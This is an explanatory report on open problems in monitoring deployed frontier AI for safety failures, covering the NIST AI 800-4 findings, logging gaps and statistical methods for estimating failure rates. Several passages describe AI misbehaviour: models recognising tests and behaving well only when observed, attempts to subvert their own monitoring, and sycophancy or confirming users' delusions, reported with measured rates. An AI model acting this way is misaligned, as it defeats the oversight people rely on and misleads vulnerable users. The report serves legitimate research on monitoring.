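# Open research questions in monitoring deployed frontier AI systems for safety failures

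## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves, and what NIST found missing

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after it has entered at least partial working use. This report covers frontier systems, which are the chat assistants, coding tools, and agents built around the most capable general-purpose models. Agents take actions with tools over many steps. Companies monitor these products for many reasons, including cost and speed. Safety monitoring is narrower and aims to detect safety failures, meaning behaviour of a deployed system that causes harm or creates a serious risk of it, whether or not anyone notices. Examples include a coding agent that deletes a customer's database without instruction and a chatbot that deepens a distressed user's delusion, even if nobody complains.

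A deployed AI system usually has a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which puts it to use in a product or workflow. They may be the same company, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chat app, or the deployer may be a bank or hospital that rents access to someone else's model. Either can monitor the system, and so can outside researchers and public bodies, though with more difficulty. They mostly look for failure modes, which are recurring ways in which a system goes wrong. A failure mode is novel if nobody anticipated it. An incident is a specific, identified event in which a system's behaviour led to harm or nearly did.

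*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, defines monitoring broadly. The definition includes tracking, evaluation and plain data collection, so a survey of users counts as much as an automated alarm does. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not how fast firms adopt AI or how AI affects the wider economy.

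### Testing, auditing and ordinary software monitoring

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before release, usually in a controlled setting. The tester picks the inputs, often has the correct answers on file, and can repeat a question as many times as the budget allows. In monitoring, real users supply the inputs, there are no prepared answers to check against, and the same situation may never recur. But monitoring provides direct evidence about the system in use.

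An auditor, preferably independent, checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, usually at one point in time. The auditor may rely on monitoring records or check whether the monitoring works. The distinction between auditing and monitoring is not firm. Attendees at NIST's workshops asked how the two differ, and one complained that third-party evaluations tend to be one-off events.

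Software engineers have monitored live systems for much longer. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 the field was settling on DevOps, in which automated checks accompany software from development into live service. MLOps later applied the same approach to machine learning. The checks typically cover whether the service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns errors. Rao and colleagues judge that such tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require. A conventional program that fails tends to crash, time out or return an error code, all of which these checks can detect. But if an AI assistant recommends a dangerous combination of drugs in a prompt, fluent answer, the checks detect nothing wrong. To find that failure, a person or another model has to read the answer and judge it. That person or model is called a grader, and the correct label used to check the grader's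 judgment is called the ground truth.

### One request and the traces it leaves

Suppose a pharmacy chain (the deployer) runs an assistant on its website, using a model it rents from a developer and reaches through the cloud company that hosts it. A customer writes that her father has a bad back and takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks for some ibuprofen for him. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the assistant should warn her, but it offers to place the order instead. Products differ, but the path of such a request is roughly as follows.

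The customer can see the conversation on her phone, but only she knows what she meant, how old her father is and whether he ever takes the tablets. The system has no record of those facts unless she writes again.

The pharmacy's application combines the customer's message with standing instructions to the model, the earlier messages and perhaps her order history, then sends it all to the model. The pharmacy can store this text with her account name, the time and any thumbs-down she clicks. The model's developer may well not see her name, even if it receives the text.

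Safety classifiers may score the text before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. These are usually smaller models trained to flag particular kinds of harmful content, such as self-harm or weapons. Whoever runs a classifier (the developer, host or pharmacy) holds the record of its scores and its decisions to pass or block. In this case the scores would probably be low, and the record would show no sign of a problem, because a request for a common painkiller doesn't resemble anything the classifiers are trained to flag.

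The model runs on the host's servers. The host can keep the input and output text, the model version and settings, and, in some products, the reasoning the model wrote out before it answered. The internal numerical states that produced the answer normally disappear immediately. If the assistant then orders the tablets, it calls a tool, here the pharmacy's ordering software, which separately records the order (one box of ibuprofen, 14:02) but not the conversation that led to it. An agent on a long task may make dozens of such calls to services run by different companies.

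Some or all of these pieces are stored in usage logs, which record what users sent and what the system answered or did. How long the logs are kept and who may read them depends on contracts and privacy law. If the father later goes to hospital with internal bleeding, an investigator would want the pharmacy's transcript, the host's record of the model version, the order entry and the medical notes, but quite possibly no single party has all four.

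Practitioners describe a similar situation. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as an obstacle, and cite Srikumar and colleagues on how developers, hosts and providers have only partial information. Similar complaints came up at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records that an investigation needs. Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may also miss problems specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page redirects the model. Replaying the request does not always help, because the system may answer differently the second time.

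An employer cannot see the work questions an employee asks an AI service through a personal account. When someone runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters its developer has published) on a private machine, none of these parties can see how it is used.

### Why testing before release is not enough

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and, in most products, picks one at random from the more likely ones. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose one in 10,000 replies to a certain kind of question is dangerous. A tester who asks 1,000 such questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous replies (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905). A product that answers a million such questions a day will give about 100 dangerous replies daily.

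That calculation assumes the tester thought of the right kind of question, but users can ask questions the tester didn't anticipate. The pharmacy's developer may have thoroughly tested drug interactions with questions that name both drugs and ask about the risk, but never with a customer who mentions one of them in passing while asking for something else. The context also changes when a company connects the model to new tools or when people nobody planned for start using it. One attendee at the NIST workshops gave children, elder care and doctors as examples of users whose presence "changes the stakes". Standard benchmarks handle such changes poorly. NIST acknowledges in its draft guidance that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and are less suited to dynamic tasks or tasks with a human in the loop (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on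 Draft Best Practices*).

Rao and colleagues note that researchers have caught models recognizing that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This raises the suspicion that the same models behave differently in ordinary use. A model may pass a test because it also behaves safely in ordinary use or because it recognized the test, and the test alone cannot show which.

Pre-deployment testing is still useful because it is the only stage at which a developer can find a failure before it reaches the public, and it allows controlled comparisons that live data rarely permit. How well these evaluations predict functionality, risk and impacts after release is an open question, and *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) includes it in a list of unsolved measurement problems at NIST. Answering it requires monitoring, because the predictions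 have to be compared with what happens after release.

### How NIST gathered its list

NIST published its report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with industry on testing AI models, began the work in April 2025 with five papers that in-house experts had suggested. Searches and the papers' references brought the total to 23. Reviewers drafted a set of monitoring categories from these papers, asked three language models to propose categories from the abstracts, and revised the results into a single draft.

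Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, held with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 participants. Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, though these figures add up to 216. The two smaller workshops were listening sessions around six questions, such as what people monitor today and what stops them from doing more. At the large one, attendees devised their own categories before they saw CAISI's draft, which was a sensible precaution against their simply agreeing with the hosts. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the report's anonymous quotations come from notes, the chat and shared documents.

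Meanwhile, the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Papers qualified if they contained a real-world example of monitoring or advanced the science of measuring AI systems after deployment, and doubtful cases were included. Two reviewers then coded the workshop material by assigning each statement to a category and, where it fitted, a type of challenge. They drew themes from the statements instead of fixing them all beforehand. Excerpts from the papers were coded under the same scheme.

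NIST identified six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring measures whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring measures whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including the quality of outputs. Security monitoring covers exposure to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide downstream effects, and its stated ideal is "human flourishing".

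The report has no separate category for safety, so findings about safety failures are scattered across nearly all of its categories. The pharmacy's bad advice belongs under functionality, or perhaps human factors. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, came up under human factors, while attempts by a model to subvert its own monitoring came up under security. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap.

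The report also sorts the challenges by type. A gap is an area that has had too little exploration or attention, a barrier is a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring, and an open question is an unsettled point about how to go about monitoring at all. The report again acknowledges that these labels are loose, and NIST did not apply them consistently. The report lists the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while *New Report*, NIST's accompanying announcement, lists methods for detecting deception as a gap. The inconsistency is minor, but "gap" suggests that somebody should start looking into the problem, while "barrier" suggests that people have already tried and got stuck.

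### The findings that bear on safety failures

The table summarizes the gaps and barriers most relevant to safety. "All" in the middle column means Rao and colleagues found the problem in every category of monitoring.

| Finding | Type and category | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ground truth | Barrier, functionality | Correct labels come late, cost a lot or do not exist, so there is often no reference for calling an answer wrong |
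| Baselines and thresholds | Gap, functionality | Without an agreed starting level, nobody can say how large a deviation should trigger a review |
| Drift and degradation | Barrier, functionality | Inputs or behaviour move away from the baseline, and the movement is hard to detect |
| Long-term tracking | Barrier, functionality | Delayed and diffuse effects require extra logging and a long period of observation |
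| Fragmented logs | Barrier, operational | Separate components keep separate records, which are hard to join |
| User intent and perception | Gap, human factors | The text of a request does not settle what the person wanted, or how far they trusted the answer |
| Characteristics of users | Gap, human factors | Monitors need to know whether users are, say, children or doctors, without learning who they are |
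| User feedback | Barrier, human factors | Most people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who respond tend to be unhappy |
| Deceptive behaviour | Barrier, security | A model might behave well under observation and otherwise when detection is unlikely |
| Terms of service | Gap, compliance | Many organisations do not check for violations, including the use of modified models to make child abuse material |
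| Harm spread thinly | Gap, large-scale impacts | Harm across thousands of people may not show in any one person's case |
| Open-weight models | Barrier, large-scale impacts | No central party sees how people use them, and nobody can withdraw them |
| Privacy and security | Barrier, all | The records that reveal failures also contain private information |
| Incident sharing | Gap, all | There is no central place to report, and each incident database has its own criteria |
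| Visibility into models | Gap, all | Those who monitor often cannot inspect training data, components or reasoning |
| Human review at scale | Barrier, all | People cannot keep up with the speed and volume of live use |

Several of these problems depend on others. One example is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour relative to a baseline. To show that an assistant's medical advice has become worse, a team needs its earlier and current error rates, and measuring either requires someone who can tell which answers were wrong. Without ground truth, the team can still show that something has changed, but the change may not be a failure, as when the inputs drift because questions about flu rise every winter. Without good labels, even a good drift detector therefore produces alarms that nobody can interpret. This is part of why, as one attendee remarked, it is unclear what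 the plan is once an anomaly turns up.

Privacy and visibility conflict. Attendees asked for more information about deployed systems and, often at the same time, for less intrusion on users. Tamkin and colleagues, who described Anthropic's Clio tool for studying conversations in aggregate, refer to a trade-off between privacy and granularity. In the pharmacy case, a summary such as "customers ask for painkillers" protects the family's privacy but omits warfarin, the one detail that makes the exchange dangerous.

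Deceptive behaviour differs from the other items on the list because it would weaken the evidence about all of them. If a model behaves well only when it detects observation, a monitor that raises no alerts is consistent with both a safe system and an unsafe one. However, the passages that Rao and colleagues quote, from Yampolskiy and from Balesni and colleagues, are conditional: a system *could* change its behaviour, and detection is hard *if* models present themselves as aligned. These passages give reasons to worry about monitoring as a method, but they do not measure how often deployed models behave this way.

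Attendees also raised two hazards that arise even with honest models and ample data. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the data are rather than where the problem is. Response times are easier to log than harm to a customer's father, so a monitoring programme can grow for years without getting better at detecting such harm. The other is Goodhart's law, by which a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, a team told to reduce the number of flagged conversations can do so by making the classifier less sensitive.

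High costs and weak incentives make both problems worse. Attendees said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for agents on long tasks and wherever a human has to review, and that customers had little reason to pay for it as an extra feature. Some said that developers and deployers faced few requirements to consider harm to people at all. A deployer in that position will naturally monitor what is cheap to monitor rather than what matters most.

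### The questions nobody has settled

Rao and colleagues group the open questions under why, who, what, when and how. The "why" questions are how monitoring fits into risk management and how it relates to auditing. The "who" questions are who is responsible for monitoring and for fixing the problems it finds, how to keep outside testing going over time, and how to spare end users the work of checking. The "what" questions are whether existing metrics are sufficient, whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, and when an AI feature inside a larger product is too minor to monitor. The "when" questions are how often to monitor, whether events or a schedule should trigger it, and when it is acceptable to stop re-evaluating a model. Under "how", attendees asked which pre-release testing methods also work after release and how to balance automated monitoring with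 human validation.

More research would settle only some of these questions. Contracts, regulators and courts must determine who has to repair a failure. How to balance automated and human review is closer to an empirical question, since researchers can measure how often an automated grader errs and what a human check costs. It is hard to decide how often to check for a failure without some idea of how often it occurs and how fast it does damage, and that information is mostly missing.

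Keller and colleagues place such problems in a wider programme of measurement research. They ask about validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. A count of flagged conversations, for instance, may be labelled "harm" but measure a classifier's sensitivity to certain words. They also ask when one AI system can be used to evaluate or monitor another, and how to check that it does so reliably. On interpretation, they ask how to state uncertainty, what baseline to compare results with, and how much detail to report. In the pharmacy example, if an assistant misses one interaction in a thousand, that rate should be compared with how many a busy human pharmacist misses. Their remaining questions concern measurement in the field, including how to trace changes in real outcomes over time and how to establish whether a safeguard caused an improvement or merely preceded it.

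### How much weight the list can bear

The NIST report is good evidence of what people in the field find hard, because most of the main difficulties appeared both in the workshops and in the literature. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, since the early papers shaped the categories that attendees discussed, and the attendees then suggested further papers. Even so, a problem such as missing ground truth, which researchers describe in print and practitioners raise unprompted, is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

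The NIST report counts statements and papers, which shows how much attention each problem gets but not how large it is. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. That could be right, but the mix of people at the workshops may also explain some of the difference. About 84 of the 157 attendees at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms (they could choose more than one role). The report doesn't estimate how often safety failures occur. It also includes no tests of remedies, so it gives no grounds for preferring one monitoring tool or policy to another.

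A short entry on the list is not a sign of a small problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) is a similar catalogue for the rest of risk management, which leaves out monitoring to keep the scope manageable. It warns that when it lists few problems in an area, the reason may be that nobody understands the area well enough to say what is wrong. Security has only one entry of its own in NIST's tables, partly because other security problems are listed under the cross-cutting headings, and it would be rash to conclude that security monitoring is nearly solved.

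Ziosi and colleagues also sort the problems they list into three kinds, which NIST's labels do not allow: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to carry out agreed practices. Detecting deception is a problem of the first kind. Checking whether customers violate the terms of service looks, at least in part, like the third, something organisations could do but often don't. Funding a research programme would therefore help with detecting deception but do little to get organisations to check for violations.

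The findings are also limited by their age. The workshops took place in spring 2025 and the literature review includes nothing later than June of that year, and agents have since become far more capable and more widely used. Some of the supporting evidence does not come from deployed systems. Rao and colleagues base their claim that monitors need access to a model's inner workings on Che and colleagues' work on evaluation before release, and extend that work to monitoring by argument. The extension is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much such access would improve monitoring in live use.

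### What NIST has published since

In March 2026, NIST invited comments on how it could best support monitoring. By then it had already released draft guidance on benchmarks, which was open for comment until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). No dedicated NIST guide to monitoring deployed systems could be found as of early December, but the agency had released more drafts on related subjects. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. Later that month, it released a draft on evaluating uplift, the added ability that people gain from AI help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

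The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", though the subject is still AI. An executive order now requires federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Work on incidents comes closest to monitoring. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST issued in October with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity and validating the monitors. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". In November, NIST published its account of the May workshop, which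 more than 400 people had attended. The account, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. This work could lead to new or revised guidance on keeping logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST has set no deadlines for it. Workshop participants had run into the same problem as the pharmacy, because the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that investigators want are also the records most likely to contain sensitive information.

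## How often a known failure occurs

Once a team can describe a failure, it can try to measure its prevalence, usually as the share of messages, conversations or users that show the failure or a sign of it. The result depends heavily on which unit is counted. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant in a week, and each has 20 conversations of 10 messages. For each of two people, the assistant encourages a delusion in five messages of one conversation. The failure then reached 0.2% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.005% of messages. The rate per user is 40 times the rate per message, though both describe the same ten messages. User rates also rise with the length of the period, because someone who has one such conversation a year counts towards the rate for the whole year but for only one of its weeks.

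A failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude assistant from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, with higher rates for those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The same cases make up about 0.5% of all 639,000 conversations. The 9% figure is more useful to someone about to ask for advice, while the 0.5% is a lower bound for Claude's traffic as a whole because it excludes any sycophancy about people's code or essays.

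The unit also limits what a grader can notice. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that build up over many messages or appear only across separate conversations. A grader that sees one message at a time will miss these, however good it is.

### What a grader's errors do to the count

Nobody can read ten million conversations, so developers mostly use models as graders. A grader's recall is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, depends on both rates and on how common the failure is.

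Suppose 1 in 10,000 of those ten million conversations contains the failure, and the grader has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which most people would consider excellent.

| | Contains the failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain the failure, and the flagged rate is eleven times the true rate. If the failure occurred in 1 conversation in 100, about 90% of the conversations flagged by the same grader would contain it.

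*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of posts. Imperfect recall lowers the count by the same proportion however rare the failure is (a tenth in the example above), but false positives inflate the count by a larger proportion as the failure gets rarer. When 0.1% of views are real violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the detections false. The Pinterest team therefore writes its grading prompts to keep false positives low while keeping recall above a set minimum.

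### Correcting the count

If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. The flagged rate equals recall × true rate, plus false-positive rate × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. In the example, (0.0010899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

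However, the answer is right only because the example assumes that the false-positive rate is known exactly. If that rate were 0.05%, the same 10,899 flags would imply a true rate of about 6.6 per 10,000. An error of one in 2,000 in the false-positive rate therefore changes the estimate more than sixfold. If the team instead believed the rate was 0.12%, the formula would return a negative number. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out this defect, which occurs whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed false-positive rate.

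Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough to place the true failure rate between 0.5 and 1.5 per 10,000 would require people to label roughly 1.9 million harmless conversations by hand. At a minute each, that is about 32,000 hours of work. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion algebraically. They find that when violations are rare, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for most of the variance in the corrected estimate, so they check mostly harmless items.

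*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Reusing old error rates also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new model as on the old one. That assumption might fail even after an update that changes only the assistant's tone.

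Checking the flags themselves takes much less work. If people read 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged conversations, chosen at random, they will find about 83 real cases. From that they can estimate, without knowing the false-positive rate, that the flagged set contains between 710 and 1,090 real cases, allowing for sampling error. But this estimate leaves out the 100 cases that the grader missed among almost ten million unflagged conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of those conversations to find one missed case.

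A grader's poor recall can go unnoticed for a long time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader with a recall of about 0.2, used on agents that handle customers' transactions. In one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people independently label some of the conversations. If such a grader flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates that the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. This range is a rough illustration because the recall figure counts kinds of defect, while the flagged rate counts turns of conversation.

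Planting known cases is another way to estimate recall. Outside testers did something close to this for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. They wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI replied that alerts may take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. As this dispute illustrates, planted cases measure recall only if the system treats them as it would treat a real user's messages.

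### When a review finds nothing

If a failure occurs at a true rate of p, the chance that a review of n randomly chosen conversations finds no cases is (1 − p) to the power of n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

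A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still happen ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 30 million conversations if the grading is perfect, 33 million if the grader's recall is 90%, and 150 million if its recall is 20%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would also flag 30,000 of 30 million harmless conversations, and people would have to confirm that each one was harmless before the team could report a count of zero.

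The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent draws from the traffic of interest. A team learns less from thirty conversations with one user than from one conversation with each of thirty users, and finding no failures in a sample from March does not guarantee a low failure rate for a model released in April.

### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on conversations that were unlikely to contain the failure. A more efficient design gives each conversation an easily computed risk score and samples high-scoring conversations more heavily. It then weights each sampled case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky conversations does not inflate the estimate.

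In the same ten million conversations, the risk score might pick out 100,000 that contain 900 of the 1,000 real cases. Reviewers then read 10,000 conversations from this high-risk group and 10,000 from the rest. They find about 90 cases in the high-risk group and, having read a tenth of it, estimate that it contains 900. A plain random sample of 20,000 would have contained about two cases, far too few for a useful estimate.

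The other 9.9 million conversations hold the remaining 100 cases, and each conversation sampled from them represents 990. About nine times in ten, the reviewers find no cases in that sample, and the estimate stays near 900, a tenth below the true count. Most of the rest of the time they find one case, which raises the estimate to nearly 1,900. The method is correct on average, but any single estimate will probably be somewhat low and will occasionally be far too high.

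Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year. According to Dobi and colleagues, it raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. They also tested different strengths of weighting on a simulated population with a violation rate of 0.5%. Weighting the sample in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with proportional weighting because a few cases with very large weights dominated each estimate. When the researchers made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

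That last result holds only if every item has some chance of selection, which is why the Pinterest system sets a minimum weight. Even then, a failure that consistently gets a low risk score will almost never enter the sample. The pharmacy customer's request was of this kind, so the dangerous answer would be among the millions of conversations that reviewers rarely check. A chatbot developer also has a harder job than Pinterest, where one label on a popular post covers all of its views.

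Researchers have used similar ideas to generate failures directly from a model, without usage logs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates test questions where the model tends to fail, and mixes in ordinary questions so that no question's weight in the estimate becomes too large. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers and periodically shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem likely to end in the failure, based on the model's internal states. These methods estimate failure rates for inputs that a researcher can specify, so estimating rates in deployment still requires data on what users ask.

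### What OpenAI estimated in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three groups of signs in ChatGPT's traffic.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent) |
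| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The percentages therefore amount to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. These figures can't be added together without double counting, because some people show more than one kind of sign. The suicide rates for messages and users are not directly comparable, because only the message rate includes implicit signs.

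OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. The warning is justified, because the company acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to get useful recall, but the announcement gives no recall, false-positive rate or confidence interval for any of the figures. The message rate for psychosis and mania is 1 in 10,000, the same as in the worked example. If this is the raw rate of flagged messages, a false-positive rate of 0.01% could account for all of it.

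User rates can be even more sensitive to false positives. Suppose a harmless user sends 100 messages in a week and is counted if any one of them is flagged. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 messages would then wrongly count about 0.1% of harmless users, more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well guard against this, for instance by grading whole conversations or checking flags a second time, but outsiders can't tell from what it published.

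These rates also measure signs in users, such as mentions of suicide, whereas the safety failure would be a bad reply from ChatGPT. OpenAI published no absolute rate of bad replies in live traffic. It estimated that updates had reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65% for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without an absolute rate, a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

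OpenAI published absolute scores on tests, which are easy to misread as failure rates in ordinary use. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and that error rates on its tests do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's automated evaluation rated the new model's replies 91% compliant on difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure that appears to come from this score.

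### Newer estimates

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence figures, and its more recent numbers are again test results. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. By then ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so the earlier prevalence percentages would now represent more people than when they were published.

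Anthropic has supplied more data in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, which the paper calls reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. It includes confirming a user's delusions or supplying fabricated information. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The reality distortion figure is closer to a failure rate than OpenAI's figures are, because the grader judged what the assistant did, but it doesn't measure whether the conversations harmed anyone.

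With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small, giving an interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080% around the reported 0.076%. Grader error could be far larger. If the grader's false-positive rate were just under 0.04%, half of the cases it rated severe would be false positives, and the interval would be just as narrow. Sharma and colleagues compared their grader with human labels and found that over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, even though the reported rate depends on the boundary between them.

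Their pipeline also began with a smaller model that discarded conversations it classified as irrelevant. It kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. The others never reached the main grader, and reweighting the conversations that were kept cannot recover them. Their omission lowers the estimate while false positives raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

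### Which judgment counts as correct

All the calculations so far assume that a correct label exists and that people can supply it. This is usually true for a deleted database, but often not for a reply to someone in distress.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses and found that the experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a response was desirable, so the figure does not measure how reliably anyone can spot signs of psychosis in a user. It also somewhat overstates the experts' consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time.

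Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model grader and two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. The grader agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper emphasizes that the grader's recall was above 91%. If, say, 85 of the dialogues were harmful, those numbers would mean that the grader recognized only about six of the fifteen harmless ones as harmless. A grader like that would be close to useless for counting rare failures, even though its agreement with experts looks good.

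Disagreement among the experts may be the deeper problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a statistic with a maximum of 1, where 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They agreed least on suicide and self-harm. The differences were consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, with one putting safety above all, another continued engagement with the patient, and the third cultural context.

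The psychiatrists' ratings differ systematically, so averaging them produces a standard that no psychiatrist holds. Adding more raters would average out only random differences. If a strict expert finds 5 failures per 10,000 conversations and a lenient one finds 1, reporting only the average of 3 doesn't show what either expert found.

Three psychiatrists are a small group, and other studies have found better agreement. Agreement seems to depend on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated emotional support from language models, and their kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. Endorsement is much closer to what a sycophancy monitor has to assess. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria for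 answering users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write those criteria, but the raters were not experts in the field. People without a clinical philosophy of their own may find it easier to follow the criteria.

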